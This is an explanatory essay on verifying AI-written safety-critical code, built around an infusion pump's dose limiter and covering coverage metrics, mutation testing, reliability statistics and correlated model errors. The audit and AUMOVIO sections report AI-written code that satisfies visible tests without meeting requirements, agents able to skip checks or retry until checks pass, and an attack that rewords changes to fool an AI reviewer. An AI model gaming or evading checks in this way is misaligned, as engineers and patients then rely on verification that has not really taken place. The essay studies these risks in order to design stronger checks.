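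A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ tests for every combination. NASA's software engineering handbook treats MC/DC as the minimal meaningful set when running every combination is impractical. Some flight software contains decisions with 36 conditions or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 69 billion tests, or 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC can take as few as 37.

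The four pump tests catch common mistakes. If the programmer writes "and" instead of "or", or leaves out "not", the pump keeps running in test 2. But the tests can still miss a wrong operator. In several programming languages, one wrong symbol can make the code stop the pump only when exactly one of A and B is true. All four tests would still pass and MC/DC would still be complete, but the pump would keep running when the rate is high and the sensor is broken.

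Running all eight combinations would expose that fault. It would not expose either of the next two.

Suppose a hospital limits a drug to 10 milligrams an hour. The drug contains 5 milligrams per millilitre, so the pump should stop above 2 millilitres an hour, but the code uses the wrong unit and stops it above 10 millilitres an hour. The tester takes the unit from the code and tries 9 and 11 millilitres an hour. The pump runs at 9 and stops at 11, so both tests pass. On a ward, it could deliver 50 milligrams an hour, five times the limit, without stopping.

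The pump is also required to sound an alarm when its battery is low. The code contains no such check, so there is no statement to run or condition to vary, and the coverage tool still reports 100 per cent.

### Where the tests come from

DO-178C requires developers to derive their tests from the requirements, which would catch the missing battery alarm. People who quote coverage figures often overlook this rule. Coverage only measures which code those tests reached.

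1. Engineers write tests from each requirement, with normal and abnormal inputs, and work out the expected results from the requirement.
2. They check that every requirement has adequate tests. The battery alarm would need one, and the test would fail.
3. They run the tests while a tool records which parts of the code ran.
4. For any code the tests did not reach, they find out why.

The fourth step can end in several ways. If a requirement wasn't tested thoroughly enough, the engineers write more tests from it. If the code does something sensible that no requirement mentions, someone has to write a derived requirement for it. The engineers remove code that serves no purpose. They may keep code that is deliberately switched off in this version of the product, if they can show that it won't run by accident.

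A developer can reach 100 per cent much more quickly by finding an input for each untested line and copying whatever the program returns into the test as the expected result. This raises coverage without anyone comparing the line with a requirement. DO-178C does not accept this method, because tests written from the code tend to treat its output as correct and cannot reveal a requirement that the code ignores. The work used to be tedious, but a developer can now ask an agent to raise coverage to 100 per cent and get the tests in minutes.

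Models do copy faults into tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) describes a Java function that should report whether two pieces of text are the same, even if they are stored differently. The faulty version treats "abc" in an ordinary string as different from "abc" in an editable buffer. A model given the correct version wrote a test that required the two to match. Given the faulty version, it wrote a test that required them to differ, so the faulty function passed, and correcting it would have made the test fail.

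That example comes from an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues had 11 language models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods, each of which existed in a faulty and a corrected version. They measured whether test suites with higher coverage were better at exposing the fault. When the models were given the corrected code, those whose tests covered more branches also caught more faults, with a correlation of 0.86. When the models were given the faulty code, the relationship was weak in every analysis the researchers ran.

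The 0.86 correlation rests on only 13 points, one for each model setting. Among test suites from a single model, which are what a firm would normally compare, the correlation was typically below 0.2. The models date from 2025, and better ones may guess the intended behaviour more often, but guessing it from the code does not replace reading the requirement.

Tests generated from code are suited to regression testing. Once engineers have verified the dose limiter against its requirements, such tests will show when a later change alters its behaviour. For new AI-written code that has not been verified, they confirm only its current behaviour, which may be wrong. Every study of AI test generation that Zhao and colleagues reviewed gave the model the code as its main input, so researchers have usually evaluated AI-written tests that were generated from code.

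### Checking the tests with deliberate faults

Coverage does not record whether a test checked anything. A test that runs the whole stop decision and never looks at whether the pump stopped adds as much coverage as a good one. Mutation testing deals with this weakness. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change called a mutant, and runs the tests on each copy. If a test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is

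M = mutants killed / mutants created

For the pump, one mutant might replace "or" with "and", and test 2 would kill it. Another might change "above the limit" to "at or above the limit". The four tests need not include a rate exactly at the limit, so this mutant may survive. If it does, the tester learns that the boundary needs a test. A third might stop the pump only when exactly one of A and B is true. It would survive, so the tester would add a fifth test with both a high rate and an invalid sensor.

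Mutation testing is therefore a stricter check on the tests than MC/DC, and DO-178C does not require it. It takes computing time, since the tool may have to rerun the tests for every mutant. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them and a person has to identify them.

Mutation testing shares the main limit of coverage, since the tool can only alter code that exists. If the battery alarm was never written, there is no alarm code to alter. In the pump with the wrong unit, a mutant that changes the limit from 10 to 11 would fail a test at 10.5 millilitres an hour, and the mutation score would rise because the test matches the mistaken limit. Zhao and colleagues add that mutation testing starts from a suite the program passes, so any test that already exposes a fault has to be left out. The method can show that tests would fail if the code were broken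 later, but it can't help judge tests meant to find a fault the code already has.

### How well coverage predicts which faults tests find

Researchers have long disagreed about how well coverage measures test effectiveness. Andrews and colleagues studied one industrial program with known faults and called coverage "a sensible and practical measure of test effectiveness", according to *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016). The best-known contrary result came in 2014, when Inozemtseva and Holmes measured 31,000 test suites for five Java systems. A larger suite tends to cover more code and find more faults simply because it has more tests. After allowing for size, Inozemtseva and Holmes found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault detection, and they advised against using coverage as a quality target, as *Silent Success* (2026) recounts. Their study counted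 mutants, which are artificial faults, rather than real bugs.

Later studies of real bugs were, if anything, less encouraging. According to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), Kochhar and colleagues studied 100 open-source Java projects and found no significant correlation between a project's coverage and the number of bugs found after release. Gren and Antinyan (2019), in *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality*, found that code with higher coverage had slightly fewer defects, with a correlation of −0.17 for statement coverage and −0.19 for branch coverage. Squaring these correlations shows that statement coverage accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in defects and branch coverage for about 4 per cent.

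Coverage is still useful despite these numbers. Tests reached only about 30 per cent of the defective methods in seven open-source Java projects that Petric and colleagues examined, according to *Testability First!* (2019). A test that never runs a faulty method cannot find the fault, so low coverage is a clear warning. Chekam and colleagues found that fault detection rose significantly only once coverage was high. Regulated firms work at high coverage, which somewhat favours the advocates of relying on tests.

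The studies also share a weakness for this purpose because they deal mainly with ordinary software, and nobody in them wrote tests from reviewed requirements and then explained every uncovered line. Teams may also test their riskiest modules most heavily, which would hide some of the benefit of coverage in the raw correlations. A suite with 60 per cent coverage is probably inadequate for a dose limiter, while a suite with 100 per cent may be good or bad, and the firm has to look at the inputs and expected results to find out. *Testability First!* also describes the work of Schwartz and colleagues, who reached much the same view after finding that high-coverage suites missed some types of fault more often than others.

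### AI-written code that passed its tests

Coding benchmarks have produced a great deal of AI-written code that passes tests. A typical benchmark uses tasks from real software projects, such as fixing a reported bug, and counts a solution as correct if it passes a fixed set of tests. In 2025 and 2026, several groups checked how much of this code was actually correct.

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 4,487 passing solutions from five benchmarks, three of them designed to avoid weak tests. For each solution, an AI agent listed the task's requirements and wrote new tests for any that the solution seemed to violate. A new test counted only if the benchmark's own reference solution passed it and a second agent confirmed that the task had asked for the behaviour it tested. In total, 1,545 solutions (34.4 per cent) failed at least one of these tests, which lowered the models'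 success rate across all attempts from 50.6 to 33.2 per cent.

In one of the failures, the task was to let a programming language assign values to a list in steps, including backwards. The AI-written code copied the values one at a time into the original list. That works when the new values come from a separate list, which is the only case the benchmark tested. If a program assigns the list 1, 2, 3, 4 to itself in reverse, the code overwrites values it still has to read. The result is 1, 2, 2, 1 instead of 4, 3, 2, 1. A test with a separate list runs every line of the faulty loop, so full coverage would not have revealed the problem.

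In 2025, other researchers strengthened the tests of SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, and found 345 wrong patches that had been marked as passing, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that 19.78 per cent of solutions labelled solved were wrong.

Stronger tests can also be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS developers reviewed all 500 tasks before the main evaluation, found 53 with new tests that were tied to how one particular solution worked, and revised or removed those tests. OpenAI similarly says that tests taken from real projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one specific change. The audits' estimates of how much incorrect code passes therefore depend on the judgement of whoever writes the stronger tests.

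METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. The adjustment was needed because the same maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. They rejected some changes for poor style and others because the code did not solve the problem or broke something else. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each model had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, could not respond to comments.

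These rates do not transfer directly to a pump maker. Benchmark tests usually check one change, whereas a firm that follows DO-178C tests every requirement, including with abnormal inputs, and then measures MC/DC as well. The share of wrong code that passes should be much smaller at such a firm, though no study reports it. Wrong code would still pass for the same reason, which is that models sometimes satisfy the tests they can see without meeting the requirement behind them. Because models are good at passing tests, a pass is weaker evidence than it used to be, and the requirements behind the tests need more care.

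### How many hours without a failure

Engineers establish the reliability of many physical parts by running them for a long time and counting failures. A firm could test finished software the same way, ignoring the structure of the code, but showing that it meets strict safety targets would take far too long to be practical.

Suppose the software fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). If it has in fact run for t hours without failing, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that gives such a clean run only a 5 per cent chance:

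e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / t ≈ 3 / t

A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore support a claim of no more than about three failures per thousand hours. Rearranging the formula gives the test length needed for each target failure rate.

| Target: at most one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | On one unit | On 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
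| 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

The last row is the usual aviation target for a catastrophic failure. In a related calculation at NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*) worked out how long a test would run before the first failure if the chance of failure was one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. The answer was about 1.1 million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000.

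Bayesian statistics, which takes an observer's prior beliefs into account, leads to the same conclusion. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that an observer with no prior opinion who sees software run for t hours without failure should give only even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. That observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of a billion more.

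Finding and fixing bugs along the way does not shorten the test much. Frequent faults show up early, and each one that remains is rarer and takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the bugs found in one test program and estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

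Simulation speeds up testing much more for some functions than for others. Flight control software takes in new data ten or more times a second, so a simulator has little idle time to skip. A dose limiter acts only when a patient presses the button, so the firm can count requests instead of hours. For such a function, n correct answers in a row support a failure rate of at most 3/n per request. Supporting a rate of one in a million therefore takes 3 million correct answers, or a little over eight hours at 100 simulated requests a second.

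This test would be worthwhile for the pump if the simulated patients behaved like real ones, including those who press the button three times soon after the pump starts, which is how the overdose in the public pump specification came about. The team would also need an oracle, which supplies the right answer to each request. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about the oracle then become the limit. If the oracle and the code both read milligrams as millilitres, the pump will pass 3 million times despite the error.

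They also object to reading the 1993 paper as setting a fixed numerical limit. How much a firm can show depends on the system and changes as evidence becomes easier to gather. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, goes further and argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. Because this isn't practical in every case, standards are unlikely to require it, and a firm that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

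A designer can also avoid needing a failure rate too low to demonstrate by testing. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure, and the plant had to get the rest of its safety from separate equipment. On the pump, a mechanical valve could provide that additional safety.

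### Why standards also look at the process

The 3/t calculation applies to a human team's flight control software as much as to a model's, and the aviation industry has long known this. Littlewood and Strigini quote the passage in which DO-178's committee declined to set numerical error rates because "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 similarly accepts that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing, although it highly recommends such testing at its strictest safety level.

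Standards fill the gap with evidence about how the developers worked, such as plans, reviews and records, which support the implicit assurance case in DO-178C. Littlewood and Strigini argued that aviation required a very low failure probability, could not confirm that the software achieved it, and certified the software by another, insufficient method.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. This record is impressive, but it counts only software that did not do what it was meant to do. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a flight control function worked as designed when it pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor.

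How far does a good record carry over to the next product? Littlewood and Strigini offer a rough answer. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is

P = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten successes give 11/12, or about 92 per cent. The formula assumes that the next product is made by the same method. If a firm's engineers wrote the code for the first ten products and a language model writes the eleventh, it isn't clear that the earlier successes still count. If none of them do, n is 0 and the formula gives one half.

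Advocates of AI-written code can fairly answer that most of the method, including the requirements, reviews and tests meant to catch errors, has stayed the same. That is a good reason to put the figure well above one half. But nobody knows how much of aviation's record came from the checks and how much from careful programmers who made few errors. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that industry had collected little hard evidence about which practices work, so the old data will not settle the question. A firm that wants to build a new record also has to keep its method unchanged for a while, which is hard when a new model arrives every few months.

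### Operating history, and what a rewrite does to it

Products in use can accumulate more operating hours than any laboratory test. If 10,000 pumps run the same software continuously for a year without a software failure, they accumulate 87.6 million hours. The 3/t rule then gives an upper bound of about 3.4 failures per 100 million hours.

Such a figure is reliable only if hospitals notice failures and report them to the maker, and a pump that allows one bolus too many may leave no obvious sign. The rule also assumes a constant failure rate. Pumps with the clock-change error could run on every ward without a fault from April to the following March, then all fail on the same night.

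Changes to the software weaken the evidence too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so the maker can regain confidence only by running the new version for a long time. They therefore recommend small changes. If the maker changes only one well-separated part, most of the program's history still applies.

A full rewrite gives up that advantage, because the pumps accumulated their 87.6 million hours on the old program. Rewrites used to be rare in regulated products, partly because they cost so much. Now that agents can port half a million lines in 11 days, coding costs no longer discourage rewrites, and a maker may be tempted to replace an old, ugly, well-proven program with a clean new one. That decision should account for the lost operating history as well as the cost of verifying the new program.

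The maker can recover part of it. If the old pumps recorded every button press, setting and sensor reading, the team can replay a year of those records through both programs and investigate each difference in output. This works best for functions like the dose limiter, whose output depends only on recorded inputs. It is weaker where exact timing matters. It also uses the old program as the standard for correctness, so it would miss a fault that both programs share, such as missing basal overdose protection.

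After that, the new version has to accumulate its own operating hours. Running it on 500 pumps in a few hospitals for three months would provide about 1.1 million hours. Even with no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 80 times higher than the old program's.

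## Whether the checks are independent when AI writes the code and the tests

Requirement-based tests and careful review protect a patient only if the tester and reviewer do not repeat the programmer's mistake. When the standards' independence rules were written, two engineers could be expected to interpret a requirement independently. If one engineer now asks a language model to write the dose limiter and a colleague asks the same model to write the limiter's tests, both the code and the tests depend on that model's interpretation of the requirement.

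### The cost of one shared misreading

Suppose the pump's requirements contain 1,000 details that are easy to get wrong, and the programmer, the test writer and the reviewer each miss 10 per cent of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, the programmer gets 100 details wrong, the tests miss 10 of those, and the reviewer misses one of the 10, so one defect reaches patients.

Now suppose all three misread 50 of the details (5 per cent) in the same way. For example, the requirement limits the drug infused over four hours. The hospital meant any four hours in a row, but all three read it as fixed four-hour blocks starting at midnight. A patient could then receive the full amount at 3.50 and again at 4.10. The programmer builds this, the tester expects it, and the reviewer approves it. All 50 misread details end up as defects in the pump, along with about one from the other 950.

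If s is the share of details that everyone misreads together and m is each person's miss rate on the rest, the share that escapes is

E = s + (1 − s) × m³

| Shared misreadings (s) | Each person's miss rate (m) | Defects that escape, per 1,000 details |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 |
| 5% | 10% | 51 |
| 5% | 5% | 50 |
| 2.5% | 10% | 26 |

Making all three people twice as careful would remove one of the 51 defects, as would adding a fourth checker with the same misreading. Halving the shared misreadings would remove 25. The 10 per cent miss rate is only for illustration, since reviewers often miss far more, but the size of s matters most whenever the separate miss rates are low.

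### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Researchers have tried to measure how often separate programmers make the same mistake. Much of that work concerns N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs every version on the same input and uses the majority answer. This can make software far more reliable if the versions fail independently.

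*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of that condition. Students at two universities wrote programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. They worked alone, could not discuss the project, and had 15 sample inputs with the right answers. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that they would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

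Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. Twenty-three were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight failed. The published statistics imply that if the programs had failed independently, there would have been only about 126 shared failures.

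About half the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but gives different answers when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The student with the most experience of real-time programming shared several faults with other students. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same error. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had cleared of ambiguities.

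Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They called the programming process casual and the acceptance tests too short, and argued that a six-page specification left little room for different designs. Their own experiment at UCLA, which followed stricter rules, had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

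In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail together, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence. A NASA study that did test for it, using 20 programs from four universities and a method close to UCLA's, also rejected independence. One of the critics had taken part in that study.

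The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on the narrow question of independence. Their own figures show that separate versions help a lot, and they never claimed otherwise. A single program failed about 700 times per million inputs on average, and three programs voting together failed about 40 times. The published failure counts imply that three programs would have failed about once per million inputs if their failures had been independent.

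The critics were right that short student programs for one problem cannot show how much separate versions help elsewhere. A firm cannot easily settle the matter by experiment either. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need.

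The reply also argues that if programmers tend to make a certain error, the people who prepare the test data probably tend to make it too. Leveson and a colleague later compared methods on eight versions of a program and found that even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Repeating the experiment has become practical because AI agents can write the separate versions. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models between them and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of those 48, 27 never failed on a million inputs, a larger share than among the students' programs.

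Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if their failures were independent. Many programs, including some written in different languages with different companies' tools, made the same geometry mistake. The specification asks for the smallest circle that can contain three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three. The circles are the same for some triangles, but for a long, flat triangle the circle through all three points can be far larger.

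When two programs from the same agent system had each failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65 per cent of pairs. For programs from different systems the figure was 55 per cent, so using different systems helped only a little.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of all single-program failures, and two sound programs easily outvote it. The worst trio still failed 419 times because at least two of its programs were wrong on the same inputs. Voting therefore protects a firm poorly against mistakes that programs share, though it works well against a single bad program.

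*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five programming languages. On average, 65.9 per cent of the pairs of solutions to a problem failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 71.8 per cent. This is a concern for a dose limiter, because its most dangerous inputs are at the limit.

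Nogueira and colleagues also found that voting among five versions captured 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have given, and only 24 per cent when one model wrote all five. Asking the model for creative solutions or step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference. No combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair solved 97 per cent of its problems, and one member of that pair solved 98 per cent by itself.

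### How alike the models' mistakes are

Similar evidence exists outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

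Kim and colleagues then used one model to grade the others' answers, as a firm might use one model to review another's code. The grader overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Polling many models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, lower than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but nobody could have known which one without already knowing the law. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three suppliers' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

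That last comparison suggests that a second model is a weaker substitute for a second person than it looks. But the comparison is based on predicting events, and no study here compares human and AI reviewers on the same safety-critical code.

Researchers disagree about whether models will share fewer errors as they improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. In the contest problems, by contrast, the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, perhaps because they avoided the simple errors that weak models share. The studies used different tasks, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models on the market. A firm should not assume that the next model release will make its checks either more or less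 independent.

### A fresh session, a second model or another supplier

The easiest way to separate the tests from the code is to have the model write the tests in a new session, where it cannot see the conversation that produced the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this helps. They collected faulty programs that five models had written for standard Python tasks and kept the faults that were hardest to expose. The model then wrote tests either in the same conversation as the faulty code, as a developer might ask it to, or in a new session with only the task description.

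Tests written in the same conversation as the code detected about 14 per cent of the faults, while tests written in a fresh session from the description alone detected 25 per cent. All five models did better in the fresh session. Neither the number of tests nor the line coverage, which was above 95 per cent in both arrangements, explained the difference. Konstantinou and colleagues think the most likely cause is the quality of the tests' expected results.

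Tests written from both the requirement and the code detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone. Models that could see the code mostly followed it, and prompting them to reason first or to verify their own tests did not close the gap. The test writer therefore has to work without seeing the code, and telling it to read the requirement carefully is not enough.

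Even in the fresh session, three quarters of these difficult faults went undetected. A model in a new conversation can still misread the requirement in the same way, even though it can no longer copy a fault from the code.

Adding a different model might reduce that risk. For two checkers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for B, the chance that both accept something false:

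B = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the two checkers accept, and r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose two AI reviewers each accept 10 per cent of faulty functions. If their errors were independent, both would accept 10 of every 1,000 faulty functions. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 42.

The example's correlation of 0.36 is the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of models from the same family judging simple factual claims. Pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, which would reduce the 42 in the example to 33. A reviewer from the same family that accepted only 5 per cent of faulty functions would reduce the 42 to 29, so in this example a more accurate reviewer helps more than one from a different family.

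The measured benefit was even smaller. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims, compared with 8.9 per cent for two models from different families. Another method of reading the models' judgements from their internal signals gave 8.4 per cent for the same family and 8.9 per cent for different families. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so a firm would learn much more from testing its own pair on known defects than from checking who made the models.

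*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) did find that adding a second model improved review. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation that one model had written. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by a strong model from another developer raised the share to 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by the strong outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the outside model may just have been a better reviewer. A cheap model from another developer was no better than the original model. Song also excluded one set of records because it could not be shown to be genuine model output, so the result deserves only modest weight.

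Song counted the errors that reviewers found, but a reviewer that also rewrites code can add new errors. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) proposes a stricter measure that compares the program's correctness before and after the review and counts the reviewer's fixes separately from the faults it introduces. For a pump maker, the number of introduced faults would matter as much as the number of fixes.

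### The AUMOVIO study

A firm can also separate the checks from the agent by deciding who runs them. Zinovyeva and colleagues, from Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO, let developers run their assistant's verification tool themselves because "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check".

The team scored 822 functions, 574 in C and 248 in C++, against rules that AUMOVIO's engineers selected. For each function, the models received the signature, the documentation, the linked requirements and the full set of rules. The team compared the generated code with AUMOVIO's production code, written before the assistant existed. The table gives the average number of rule violations per function for two of the models and for the engineers.

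| | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

In C, the engineers' code broke about twice as many coding rules as Qwen3's. Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute this to the checkers, which search one function at a time for fixed patterns. One rule requires a function to check that a pointer (the address of some data) is valid before using it. An engineer often omits the check because the calling function has already made it. The checker doesn't examine the calling function, so it records a violation.

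The models added such checks almost everywhere and scored well. In a small embedded computer, the extra checks take up memory and make it harder to work out the longest running time, so they can be a drawback. The C++ results support this explanation. The C++ rules deal more with AUMOVIO's own conventions for how parts of the program connect, which its engineers follow by habit, and the engineers beat both models on those rules.

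The comparison also has a common source, because the models wrote their code with access to the same rules that were used to score it. A firm that gives an agent its checklist and then uses that checklist to accept the code has measured how well the agent follows the checklist. The team did not compile the functions, run tests on them or check whether they met their requirements, so it is unknown which code had fewer real defects.

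In the pilot with nine developers, the verification tool was narrowly the most used, with four of ten votes against three each for generating and editing code. These figures come from a survey of volunteers, not usage records. One of the nine said the assistant's code always followed the rules, and five said it did most of the time. Despite these good ratings, the developers had not stopped checking the code.

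Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that a generator and a checker from the same model family may miss the same defect, so they keep the checker independent of the generator. Their design still lets a busy developer skip the check. A firm could prevent this by having the server that builds the product run every required check and reject any change that fails.

The agent should not be able to try its code repeatedly against all of those checks either. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker kept rewording a change and trying it on a private copy of an AI review system. The attack succeeded in every case tested. An agent that edits code until the checks pass is not trying to get a bad change approved, but it also gets many attempts, and one may pass without meeting the requirement.

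### Which separations matter most

People should write the requirements, because every later check depends on them. If a model drafts the requirements from a short request and then writes the code and the tests, all of them will follow a single interpretation of what the patient needs. People also leave things out, as the pump specification that omitted basal overdose protection shows. A second person who knows the ward, such as an anaesthetist or a pharmacist, therefore has to challenge the requirements before anyone prompts a model.

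The test writer can expose misreadings with little effort by working out a few awkward cases by hand and showing them to the person who wrote the requirement. If asked whether a patient may have the full dose at 3.50 and again at 4.10, that person would immediately say no, and the fixed-block misreading would never reach the code.

The tests should come from the requirements, and whoever writes them should not see the code. For a log viewer, a model in a new session without access to the source files may be enough. For a dose limiter, an engineer should decide the expected results, and a model can write the test script. The engineer's time reduces what the firm saves by generating the code, but without it the code and the expected results would both depend on the model's interpretation of the requirement.

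The required checks should run where the agent generating the code cannot skip them, change them or see all of them. This means giving the agent no write access to the acceptance tests and hiding some of those tests from it until the code is frozen. The setup takes little work, since most of it is file permissions and server settings.

Using a different supplier's model comes after these three. It costs little to add and may catch errors that the first model repeats, but the gains so far are modest and uneven. A firm that can afford only one AI reviewer should choose whichever finds the most planted defects in the firm's own code, even if the same company made the model that wrote that code.

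## Whether formal proof can replace reading and testing

With formal proof, a firm could stop relying on testers and reviewers to find errors. An engineer states mathematically what the code must do, the AI writes the code and a proof that it does so, and a program checks each step of the proof. If the checker accepts the proof, the code meets its specification for every possible input, including those no tester would have tried. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the checker rejects faulty proofs.

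AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* (November 2026) is headlined "No One Should Trust AI to Write Their Code". It recommends AdaCore's own commercial product, GNAT Foundry, which combines AI code generation with proof in the SPARK programming language and, according to the subtitle, "proves every line". AdaCore's *How to Prove the Correctness of AI-Generated Code Using Formal Methods* (2026) argues that traditional testing is not enough because models are non-deterministic and prompts in ordinary language are ambiguous. The first reason matters little once engineers have frozen the code, but the second is serious.

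GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, applies the same idea to ordinary software. People review what the program should do, a proof tool takes over the line-by-line checking, and tests cover what can't be proved.

### Proving the dose limiter

Suppose the pump stores its past boluses, each with a time tᵢ and a volume vᵢ. When the patient asks for a bolus of volume V, the function adds up the boluses from the last P hours and compares the result with the limit L. To keep the example short, it ignores basal delivery. An engineer first writes a contract in two parts:

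- The precondition states what must be true before the function runs. The record holds at most 1,000 boluses, each volume lies between zero and the pump's maximum, and no bolus has a time later than now.
- The postcondition states what the function guarantees. It grants the request exactly when S + V ≤ L, where S is the sum of every vᵢ with tᵢ > now − P.

The code goes through the record in a loop and keeps a running total T. A prover cannot try every possible record, so it needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true after every pass:

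After k boluses, T equals the sum of those among the first k that fall within the last P hours.

From the contract and the invariant, the tool generates proof obligations, which are small mathematical claims that together imply the contract.

1. Before the first pass, k and T are both 0, and a sum of no volumes is 0, so the invariant holds.
2. If the invariant holds after k boluses, it holds after k + 1. If the next bolus falls within the period, both sides grow by its volume. Otherwise neither changes.
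3. When the loop ends, k has reached the end of the record, so T = S. Comparing T + V with L then gives the answer that the postcondition requires.
4. The loop always ends, never reads past the end of the record, and never produces a total too large for the processor to store.
5. Every part of the program that calls the function makes the precondition true first.

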